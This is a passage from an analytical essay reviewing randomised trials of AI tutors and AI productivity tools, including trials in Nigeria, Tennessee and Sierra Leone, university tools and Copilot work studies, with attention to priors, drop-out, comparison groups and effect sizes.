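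The prior for maths comes from the November 2026 update of the review by Strohmaier and colleagues, which pooled 37 studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* reports small effects on learning to program, which point to a much lower prior mean, between 0.06 and 0.21 SD. With that mean and a prior SD of 0.15, the estimate for the small trial would be between 0.26 and 0.37 SD.

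In the last row, the effects vary so much between studies that the formula barely shrinks any estimate. This is a poor reason to believe the small trial, because much of that variation probably comes from differences in the studies' methods, not in the AI tools.

A prior should describe all similar trials, including unpublished ones. The formula then corrects for lucky results attracting more attention, but not for a team measuring ten outcomes and reporting the best one.

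Often nobody has such a complete record. In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single small study instead. In their example, 94% of the treated patients in a 200-patient pilot study survive, compared with 90% of the others. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true difference is 1 point, a main trial planned around the pilot's figure would need 16 times as many patients to detect it reliably.

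They instead start with the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended. It will work less well for many people, so they halve the figure. They then assume that half of people get nothing from it, perhaps because those people don't take the pill or don't pay attention in class, and halve the figure again. The expected average is therefore a quarter of the original figure. For marketing, which most people ignore, they assume that 90% get nothing and divide the original figure by 20.

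If an AI tutor could raise the scores of a pupil who used it well by 0.40 SD, this rule would give an average of 0.10 SD, the same as the illustrative prior. The fractions are defaults, and better information should replace them. In Nigeria, 3.5% of the pupils offered the programme never attended. If they were the only ones who got nothing from it, the expected average would be 0.19 SD, though presumably some who attended also learned nothing. The rule gives only the prior's mean, so the analyst still has to decide how much programmes differ.

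### When the AI keeps improving

The best objection to this is that AI models improve every few months, while a teaching programme stays much the same from year to year. So a prior based on old school programmes may be too low, and a null result from an old model may be out of date.

Recent forecasts support the objection. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the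 end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94%.

Forecasters have not always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Anyone who assumed in 2025 that progress was about to slow down would have been badly wrong.

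Reviews of research go out of date for the same reason. Strohmaier and colleagues mention a February 2025 review that discussed ChatGPT's weaknesses in maths, most of which later versions had overcome. The review was based on studies available up to May 2024, so its evidence was at least nine months old when it appeared.

A reader who expects current models to help more than older ones can raise the prior mean in the formula, and one who is unsure how much has changed can raise the prior SD. Readers can also give an old result less weight. Suppose a trial in 2024 found an effect of exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.10 SD. With the illustrative prior, the estimate is 0.03 SD. If new models have typically changed such effects by 0.20 SD in either direction, the trial is a much less precise measure of the effect of current tools. Its squared standard error becomes 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05,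 and the estimate rises to 0.07 SD. A reader with good reason to think that new models have increased the effect would choose a higher estimate still.

However, better models do not fix a poor comparison. Imagine that a chatbot programme raises scores by 0.24 SD, of which 0.15 comes from extra lesson time and 0.09 from the chatbot. If a new model doubles the chatbot's contribution, the next trial will find 0.33 SD. A reader who credits the chatbot with the whole gain will still overstate its effect by 0.15 SD. Better models also can't make a narrow test broader or supply scores for pupils who missed it.

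A higher score for the model does not guarantee a similar gain for its users. Todd's comparisons mostly concern what AI systems can do alone, or how much money they earn. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In education, there is no clear sign that effects on learning are growing as fast as the models' abilities. Strohmaier and colleagues' average for maths fell from 0.57 to 0.52 SD between their fifth and sixth versions, after they added five studies and removed two. That change is too small to show a decline, and the new studies differed from the old ones in more than the model.

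Improvements in AI can also reduce uplift, because uplift depends on what people would otherwise use. As free chatbots get better, a school's special AI tutor may add less to what pupils can already get on their phones. An old study that found a large gain may therefore be as out of date as an old null result.

### What a mistake would cost

How to act on an estimate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and the harms are rarely equal. *Principles and Guidelines* says that overestimating AI can lead people to adopt it hastily and rely on it too much, while underestimating it can lead to complacency and too little spending on safety.

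A school choosing software should act on the likely effect and doesn't need 95% certainty. If it buys a useless product, it wastes some money and lesson time but can cancel the subscription next year. Rejecting a good product would deprive its pupils of a modest benefit. IDinsight's *Informing specific decisions with data and evidence* recommends fitting the standard of proof to what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, which can mean accepting less certainty.

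It also helps to ask how likely the effect is to be large enough to matter, as Mathematica's *Moving Beyond Statistical Significance* suggests. Suppose software is worth its price if it raises scores by at least 0.10 SD. With the illustrative prior, the chance of this is about 93% for the product in the 64-person trial and 97% for the Nigerian programme. Both look like good purchases if the comparison and the test were sound.

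Someone guarding against a catastrophe should also look at the top of the confidence interval, because waiting for a statistically significant result would be reckless. Suppose 6 of 100 people succeed at a dangerous task with AI, and 4 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to 8, so it is not statistically significant. But at the top of the interval, AI would triple the success rate, from 4% to 12%. If a safeguard costs $1 million and the disaster would cost $1 billion, the safeguard is worth buying as long as it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one in a thousand.

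*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, so an estimate has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero instead of two. This reduces false discoveries, but in a safety trial it also makes a real danger easier to miss. The paper also recommends reporting effect sizes and intervals, which are the figures to look at in a safety trial.

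*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further and concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favors describing how AI changes what people do, because regulators are not currently making a yes-or-no decision that depends on a single result. I agree that a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" is of little use here, but the number of participants still matters because it determines how much danger the trial can rule out. If the success rates in the invented trial stayed the same, the top of the interval would fall from 8 points to 5 with 400 people in each group, and rise to almost 11 with 50 in each group.

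Small trials tend to give wide intervals, so looking only at the top of the interval would make the smallest trials the most alarming. A sensible response to a wide interval is to take cheap precautions at once and run a larger trial before paying for expensive ones. Shrinkage can help rule out implausible values, but only with a suitable prior. A prior based on school programmes would be a bad choice for a dangerous task, because it would treat large effects as almost impossible before anyone had tested for them.

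Decisions about schools and decisions about safety also call for different trials. A school needs to know what ordinary pupils will get from the product it can buy. For safety tests, most of the researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought participants should already know how to use AI or be trained to use it. Finding the most that AI could add may also require models without their usual safeguards. If untrained people gained little from a restricted chatbot, that would reassure a school worried about misuse by its pupils, but it would be weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

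## Randomised trials of AI tutoring

In the spring of 2024, first-year pupils at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, could sign up for after-school English sessions with a chatbot. De Simone and colleagues had chosen schools with computer labs. Of the eligible pupils, 52% volunteered, and a lottery gave 657 of the volunteers a place. The other 671 had only their ordinary lessons. In earlier exams the volunteers had done slightly better than other pupils in one term and slightly worse in the next, so they were not obviously stronger academically. But they may have been more interested in computers or had more free time after school.

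The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. About 30 pupils at a time worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. The first session was an introduction, and each of the others covered a topic from the English curriculum. The teacher supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply hand over answers. While the pupils chatted, the teacher walked round the room keeping them on task, and the session ended with a class discussion.

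The pupils then took a multiple-choice test that experts had written for the study, and their school's usual English exam.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Standard error | Effect after weighting for drop-out (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.24 | 0.068 | 0.19 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.077 | 0.30 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | 0.076 | 0.10 |
| Whole test | 0.31 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0.13 |

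The large effect on knowledge of AI is unsurprising, since the sessions taught pupils about AI and their ordinary lessons presumably did not. The gain on the school's broader exam, which the researchers did not write, is good evidence that the pupils learned more than the answers to a narrow test.

### Missing pupils and one unusual school

Only 422 of the 657 pupils with a place took the final test, and only 337 of the 671 others.

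De Simone and colleagues checked in two ways whether the drop-out had biased their results. They first gave extra weight to pupils who resembled the missing ones in sex, school and earlier exam marks. They say this left the results largely unchanged, but it cut the effect on the school's exam by a third, to 0.13 SD (interval 0.02 to 0.25). Weighting also can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as motivation.

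In their second check, De Simone and colleagues calculate a worst case and a best case for the effect. A larger share of the chatbot group took the test, so they discard enough of that group's test-takers to make the shares equal. Discarding the highest scorers gives the worst case, and discarding the lowest gives the best. They report that the effect on English lies between 0.20 and 0.24 SD.

Those bounds look much too narrow. Making the shares equal means discarding about 22% of the chatbot pupils who took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22% lowers the group's average by about 0.38 SD, which would turn a gain of 0.24 SD into a loss of 0.14 SD. The researchers did the calculation school by school, which can narrow the bounds, but hardly by that much. The true effect is probably far from the worst case, which assumes that all the surplus test-takers were top scorers.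 Even so, the drop-out is a more serious weakness than the researchers suggest.

The result also depends heavily on one large school, Idia College. Without it, the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.156 SD, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.32. Leaving out any other single school gives an effect between 0.29 and 0.36 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute the change to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly widens the interval and doesn't tend to halve the estimate. The figures imply an effect of 0.6 to 0.7 SD at Idia College, and nobody has explained why it was so large. Idia College was also one of the few schools where more comparison pupils than chatbot pupils took the test, about 117 against 102.

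The researchers argue that their estimates are, if anything, too low. Pupils with a place could pass on what they learned to classmates without one, and some comparison pupils got into the sessions. Power cuts, internet failures and trouble creating accounts took up part of the first weeks. These problems would shrink the measured effect, but they have no bearing on whether the pupils who skipped the test differed from those who took it, or whether the chatbot caused the gain.

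### From six weeks to a full year

De Simone and colleagues project an effect of 1.55 SD over a full school year if attendance matches what they observed, 1.2 SD if pupils attend half of the sessions, and 2.2 SD if they attend every one. The last figure is larger than the effect Bloom claimed for human tutors.

The projection multiplies a gain of about 0.03 SD per session by the number of sessions in 36 weeks, which assumes that the seventieth session would teach as much as the seventh. The researchers support this by showing that pupils who attended more sessions gained more, in roughly a straight line. But the lottery decided only who got a place. Pupils chose how often to come, and those with better earlier marks came more often. Nobody attended more than twelve sessions, so the data can't show what further sessions would add. The 0.03 also includes questions on AI and digital skills,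 and the gain for English alone is 0.025.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) compared two ways of using the same lesson time in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the two school years from 2024 to 2026. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with the AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo offers hints and questions but doesn't give answers.

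The other grades continued with their usual remedial work. Depending on the school, this included small-group teaching, worksheets and practice software without a conversational tutor. Fourteen of the 18 schools used such software. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so the trial tests Khan Academy with Khanmigo against a realistic alternative.

Pupils leave the remedial sessions once their scores are high enough. Counting only those who remained would have left out the pupils the programme had helped most, so the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. By the last term, 40% of the pupils in the analysis no longer attended the sessions. The researchers measured the outcome with MAP, a maths test the district gives all its pupils three times a year.

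| School year | Average hours on Khan Academy | Effect on all assigned pupils (SD) | Standard error | Implied effect on pupils still in the sessions (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.7 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 2025–26 | 10.8 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.14 |
| Both years together | | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.09 |

For the two years combined, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.13 SD a year. The main registered analysis, which measured progress within each term, found a gain of 0.04 SD a term, or 1.3 percentile ranks, which just reached significance. The second year looks better than the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 0.14 in the last column rests on the assumption that pupils stop benefiting as soon as they leave the sessions. If some of the benefit lasts, the true figure is lower.

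### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

The researchers could also see how 563 pupils used Khanmigo in the second year. Of these, 96% tried it at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Most of the messages were brief. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were low-effort replies, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with maths. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

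Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from well-chosen practice, not from conversation with the AI. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found average gains of 0.005 SD per hour of practice, and up to 0.009 in the classes that used it most efficiently. The gain in this trial was between the two, at 0.007. Among pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more on the test, but the number of chats made no difference once the researchers controlled for skills mastered.

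The last comparison is weaker than it looks because, if a chat helps a pupil master a skill, controlling for mastery hides the chat's contribution. The comparison with earlier research is better evidence, though it compares a randomised trial with studies that did not assign practice at random, and the 0.007 estimate has a wide margin of error. The tutor may have helped a little, but the test scores are also consistent with no effect.

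Oreopoulos and Low think the main obstacle is getting pupils to engage with the tutor, which they attribute more to pupils' habits and motivation than to defects in the AI. The trial can't really distinguish these explanations, because pupils may also ignore a tutor that doesn't help them much. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it did not detectably change. Even if pupils used the tutor more, they might not learn more. In another trial that Oreopoulos and Low cite, human tutors encouraged children to use a reading program, and the children used it more but read no better.

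The researchers registered Tennessee's annual state maths exam as a second main outcome, but its results were not yet ready when they published in August 2026. The state exam is a stricter test because Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose each pupil's exercises, so the practice may match MAP more closely than it matches the state exam.

### Chatbots in ordinary lessons

Pupils in Sierra Leone used a chatbot far more, in lessons their teachers had built around it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. In two of their four weekly maths periods, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is meant to teach and not just give answers. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups took the same one-day training course before they knew which classes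 would get the chatbot.

After eight weeks of lessons, the Gemini classes were 0.26 SD ahead, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside company wrote and scored the test without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered recent lessons and the rest covered broader maths. The trial addresses two of the main doubts about the Nigerian trial, because scheduled lesson time was equal and 92% of the pupils who took the first test also took the last.

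The result is still fragile. In grade 7 the Gemini classes did 0.08 SD worse than the others, and the whole gain came from grade 8, where they were 0.35 SD ahead. There is no obvious reason why a maths tutor would work in grade 8 but not in grade 7. Pupils who started with better maths gained more, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The Gemini classes had also started about 0.17 SD behind. Without an adjustment for starting scores, the gain is 0.22 SD and not statistically significant.

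Google, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, advertises "1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. This figure is the same kind of conversion as the Nigerian "two years" and has the same problems.

The classes averaged 15 hours with Gemini, although the researchers had asked for 12. An AI model classified 91% of the conversations, by volume, as attempts to build understanding or skill. The 14.5% in Tennessee counts single messages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the pupils clearly had different reasons for writing to the chatbot. In Sierra Leone the teacher had planned the lesson around it, while in Tennessee a pupil could finish every exercise without it.

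### Tools that university teachers made themselves

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students. University teachers of subjects such as statistics and data analysis designed their own AI tools, including tutors for exam practice, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools at once and which would wait a term. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial measures what the specially designed tools add beyond these.

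The outcome was the change in results from earlier years on supervised exams taken without AI. Classes with the tools improved by 0.26 SD more than the others (interval 0.02 to 0.51). An analysis of individual students gave 0.32 SD, but the class figure is safer. For the student analysis, the teachers had to exclude anyone in an AI class who had not agreed to share their scores, about a fifth of the average class, but they kept everyone in the comparison classes. If the excluded students were weaker, the AI classes would look better than they were.

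Li and colleagues also excluded ten sets of results because students could have used AI in the exam. This was sensible, but they had not registered the rule in advance. That left 44 sets of results from the trial itself. The main analysis also dropped two classes whose teachers had not really introduced their tools, but analyses that kept them gave similar results. The teachers knew which classes had AI, and the results came from their own exams, although they had named the exams before the randomisation.

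Attendance, homework and other measures of engagement did not detectably change. But these measures miss most studying outside class, so the tools may have led students to spend more time practising.

### Shorter and smaller trials

The most striking result from a short trial comes from *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 200 Harvard physics students in two groups. One group had a 75-minute class with group work and feedback from teachers, while the other worked at home with an AI tutor that the researchers had built for the lesson. The groups swapped a week later. After the AI lesson, typical scores on a five-point quiz rose from 2.75 to 4.5, about twice the rise after the class. A good class is a demanding comparison, but students took the quiz straight after each lesson, and it covered only that lesson.

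*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, in Ghana. Pupils at five schools used it for two half-hour study periods a week, and pupils at six other schools did not. Between February and August 2023, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.13 points with Rori and 2.12 without, a difference of about 0.36 SD. The Rori pupils still had their ordinary maths lessons, so they probably got up to an extra hour of maths a week. About a quarter of the pupils dropped out. With only 11 schools randomised, one very good or very bad school could have changed the result considerably.

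AI can also advise a human tutor instead of talking to the pupil. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial of such a tool, Tutor CoPilot, in a large southern school district. About 1,800 pupils had human tutors, some of whom could press a button for suggested hints and questions. At the end of a session, 66% of pupils whose tutors had the button solved a test problem, compared with 62% of the others. Tutors who had the button used it in only 29% of sessions. The pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most.

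Other trials test whether AI can replace a human tutor. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils at five UK schools. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* explains that each tutoring session was randomly assigned to a human tutor, an AI model or ready-written hints. Pupils did at least as well with the AI as with the human tutor. But a human tutor checked every message before the AI could send it, so the trial does not show how well the AI would do unsupervised. Eedi's *Launched* describes plans for a larger trial with a standardised test.

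*StudentBench* (2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which 2,383 people practised questions from the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. They had an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or no tutor. The gains with AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent. This is a stronger finding than a failure to detect a difference, because an equivalence test has to show that any difference is smaller than a limit the researchers set. One AI tutor matched the human tutors at about a nine-hundredth of the cost per percentage point gained. However, the participants were adults practising a particular kind of question, and schools also rely on tutors to get reluctant teenagers to work.

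In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to study, with or without an AI tutor. Those with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read without it first. This is surprising given the evidence from Turkey that pupils can rely too much on a chatbot.

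Not every trial finds a benefit. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, an AI tutor made no significant difference to university students' interest, confidence or marks in an introductory marketing course.

### Comparing the trials

The table leaves out the trials that mainly compare AI with human tutors, since they don't show how much pupils gain from having AI.

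| Trial | Learning time | What the comparison group had | Test | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Up to 18 extra hours | Ordinary lessons | Test written for the study, and the school's exam | 6 weeks | 0.24 SD in English, 0.21 SD on the school's exam |
| Henkel and colleagues, Ghana | Probably up to an extra hour a week | Ordinary maths lessons | 35 questions on basic maths | About 7 months | 0.36 SD |
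| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Equal | Other remedial maths, often with software | The district's regular maths test | 2 school years | 0.06 SD a year |
| *Teaching with Gemini*, Sierra Leone | Equal | Ordinary maths lessons | Outside company's test, half on recent lessons | 8 weeks | 0.26 SD |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Equal in class, unknown outside | The same courses without the new tools | Supervised course exams | One term | 0.26 SD |
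| Fischer and colleagues, university students | Same study session | Textbook alone | Exam on the material | One session | 0.23 SD |
| Kestin and colleagues, Harvard | A class replaced by home study | A class with group work | Quiz straight after the lesson | 2 lessons | About twice the gain |
| J-PAL, Tutor CoPilot | Equal | Human tutors without AI | One problem after each session | Spring 2024 | 4 percentage points more correct |

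Extra time can't fully explain the gains. Both trials with extra time show fairly large effects, but several trials without it show effects of about a quarter of an SD. The Tennessee trial contrasts most clearly with the rest, as it ran longest, used a general test that the district gives anyway, and found the smallest effect in SDs. This is usual in education research, where long trials with broad tests tend to find smaller effects.

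Factors other than length and tests may also have contributed to the difference. The Tennessee comparison pupils had small groups and often good software, which left less room for improvement, and the pupils with Khanmigo hardly talked to it. One trial with all these features can't show which of them mattered.

The differences between the effects are also less certain than they look. The intervals for Sierra Leone and the universities both extend down to about 0.02 or 0.03 SD, well inside the range for Tennessee. If we apply the shrinkage formula with the prior for typical school programmes, the Sierra Leone and university effects fall to about 0.20 SD and the Tennessee effect stays at 0.06 SD.

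### What the AI itself added

The Nigerian lottery shows the combined effect of a chatbot, up to 18 hours of extra English, a trained teacher in the room, well-written prompts and a computer, and De Simone and colleagues credit the programme as a whole. They doubt that extra time with a teacher explains much, because human tutoring tends to have little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups. But the pupils also spent those hours practising English, which can help regardless of where the exercises come from.

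De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used older adaptive software, which adjusts exercises to each pupil's level but can't hold a conversation. In four and a half months it raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi. This shows that pupils can make gains of this size from extra sessions with a computer and no chatbot. But the Indian programme was longer than the chatbot trial, so the similar effect doesn't prove that the chatbot added nothing.

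Researchers could separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra hours by giving a third group the same sessions, teachers and computers, but with ordinary exercises. De Simone and colleagues call for trials with additional groups of this kind. Oreopoulos and his co-authors came closer to isolating the effect of an AI tutor in a small experiment with one class in Hamilton County, where they randomly varied pupils' access to the tutor. It helped pupils get the next question right, but the effect on a short test a week later, though positive, was small and too imprecise to be sure of.

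Trials can isolate other parts of a tutoring system in the same way. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,047 pupils in Taipei had the same programming lessons and the same chatbot for about five months, and only the order of the practice problems differed between groups. Any difference in their exam results would therefore show the value of choosing problems well, not of having a chatbot.

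The effect of supervision is harder to separate from the effect of the AI. According to the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria*, a small team of monitors closely supervised each session and gave feedback to keep the programme on track. In Sierra Leone, a monitor at each school prepared the devices and fixed technical problems. Few schools would have this help if they bought only the software. In Tennessee, both groups had an adult in charge of a small class, so supervision probably explains little of the difference between them. Supervision also wasn't enough to make pupils there ask the AI for help.

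The novelty of the technology could raise or lower the results. Many of the Nigerian pupils had never used a computer, and the World Bank team says the pupils spent much of the first weeks setting up accounts and learning to use one. That would hold back their English at first. But pupils may also work harder for six weeks than they would for a year, because a new machine is exciting. Teachers in Sierra Leone described children rushing to class and asking to use the tablets.

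There is little evidence yet on how long the excitement lasts. In Sierra Leone, the number of conversations fell from 1,186 in the second week to 679 in the eighth, but they became longer and the total number of messages rose. In Tennessee, pupils who first got Khanmigo in the second year gained 0.22 SD that year, while those who had started in the first year gained 0.09. Fading excitement could explain the difference, but so could chance or the departure of the pupils who had improved most in the first year. Oreopoulos and Low treat the comparison as exploratory.

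A school that can copy a whole programme doesn't need to know which part of it worked. The Nigerian result is a reasonable guide for a similar school that would provide the same teachers, prompts and after-school hours. But a school that only gives its pupils a login should expect something closer to the Tennessee result, where even supervised pupils mostly didn't use the tutor. Khanmigo costs about $15 per pupil a year, so a gain of 0.06 SD could still be good value. However, if Khan Academy's exercises produced nearly all of that gain, the school could get almost as much without the AI.

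## Timed experiments on AI and work

In studies of AI at work, people can usually use the AI while researchers measure how quickly they finish or how much they produce, because employers mostly care about assisted performance. Most tutoring trials take the AI away before testing people.

The 55.8% time saving that Peng and colleagues reported comes from an experiment in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The instructions described it as a "toy" that did not need to handle real network requests. Participants could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass, and the clock stopped when it passed them all. The researchers did not study the quality of the code beyond those tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Most of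 the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

The 55.8% figure covers only the people who finished, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. Leaving out the rest weakens the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. If those who gave up were mostly slow programmers, the group without Copilot lost more of them, and the true saving was larger than 55.8%.

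*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar experiment on writing, which Noy and Zhang ran in early 2023. They gave 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, two short tasks such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. That group took 40% less time, about 16 minutes instead of 27. Graders from the same occupations, who did not know which group had written what, also rated that group's work 0.45 standard deviations higher.

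Most of the people who used ChatGPT handed in its text with little or no editing. Those who edited it typically finished within a few minutes, and longer editing did not bring higher grades. The users' work scored no better than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had mixed in for grading. The experiment therefore mainly measured how well ChatGPT could do the tasks by itself. On tasks like these, a test of the model alone would have predicted the users' grades quite well, but such a test would not have predicted the novices' results well in the biology study.

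### What a set task leaves out

In both experiments, the researchers chose tasks that a short prompt could describe completely and that required no knowledge of a particular company. Such tasks suit a chatbot unusually well, and they resemble the tests that education researchers write themselves, on which students usually show larger gains than on general exams. The gains on these tasks are real, but most jobs also include work that the tasks leave out, such as finding out what a client wants, understanding old code or checking facts.

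Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing new code and AI cuts that time by 55.8%. If nothing else changes, the week's work takes only 17% less time.

Noy and Zhang needed tasks that anonymous people could do online in half an hour, and they could not afford to pay graders to check the facts in open-ended research. They expected the direct effects to be somewhat smaller in real jobs than in the experiment. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it had no information about their company or customers.

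Pay also affects how long people spend on a task. Freelancers who earn more by finishing sooner have a strong incentive to accept the first code that passes the tests, while an employee who will have to maintain that code for years may spend longer checking it.

### Counting output inside firms

Studies inside firms measure people's ordinary work rather than set tasks. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. An assistant based on GPT-3 read the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. A staggered rollout provides weaker evidence than random assignment, because managers might give a tool first to teams that are about to improve for other reasons.

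Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. This is a fairly good measure of output, because a quick reply that doesn't solve the customer's problem doesn't count. The less skilled agents gained about 30%, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

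Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at software outages, when the suggestions stopped appearing. Agents still did better than they had before they got the assistant, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests they had learned from it, unlike the programmers in the Trio trial, who learned less with AI. However, the agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them most closely might have improved more anyway.

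The average can also hide losses for some workers. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divided customer-service agents into five groups. Using AI cut response times by about 12% in the first group but lengthened them by about 9% in the fifth, whose customers also contacted customer service again more often.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials in which companies randomly assigned access to Copilot. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as people typed. The researchers counted pull requests, the sets of changes a developer submits for review before they become part of the shared code.

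| Trial | Developers | Effect of using Copilot on weekly pull requests | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54% | 43 |
| All three combined | 4,867 in the analysis | +26% | 10 |

The interval for the combined gain runs from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's trial carries nearly two-thirds of the weight in that estimate, and it is the only trial with a statistically significant result. An earlier trial at Accenture collapsed when layoffs hit 42% of the participants, leaving no data on who had used Copilot. Under a cautious assumption about who had used it, Cui and colleagues estimate that pull requests fell by 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the estimated combined gain to 21%.

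The estimates are noisy despite the thousands of developers because output varies so much. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, and in most weeks a developer made none. A 27% gain is about one extra pull request every four weeks. Also, only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and email reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. Soon afterwards the company ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group wanted access too.

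A pull request is also a less reliable unit than a solved customer problem. Cui and colleagues argue that each organisation's habits keep the size of its pull requests fairly stable. Becker and colleagues object that AI may lead people to split the same work into more pull requests, or to write longer code that does no more. The three trials also gave mixed results on code quality. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

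*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* compares laboratory and field studies of programming up to 2025. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were not significantly different from zero. This looks like an extreme version of the gap between effects measured with researcher-made tests and those measured with standardised tests.

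However, part of the gap comes from how effect sizes are calculated. In the writing experiment, the SD of completion times was about 15 minutes, so a saving of 26%, or 7 minutes, would be nearly 0.5 SD. At Microsoft, the SD was 1.49 pull requests a week, so a rise of 26% is only 0.15 SD. Real work varies more from week to week than a set task does from person to person, so the same percentage gain gives a smaller effect size. Percentages are safer for comparing these studies, though they still show larger effects on set tasks.

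### Sixteen developers and their own work

METR's first trial used real work, but each task was set before Becker and colleagues decided whether to allow AI for it. Between February and June 2025, sixteen developers listed tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the typical project had about 1.1 million lines of code.

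For each task, the developer wrote a description and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. Developers could use any AI tool or none on the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, and no generative AI on the other 110. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens, reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes after review, and earned $150 an hour.

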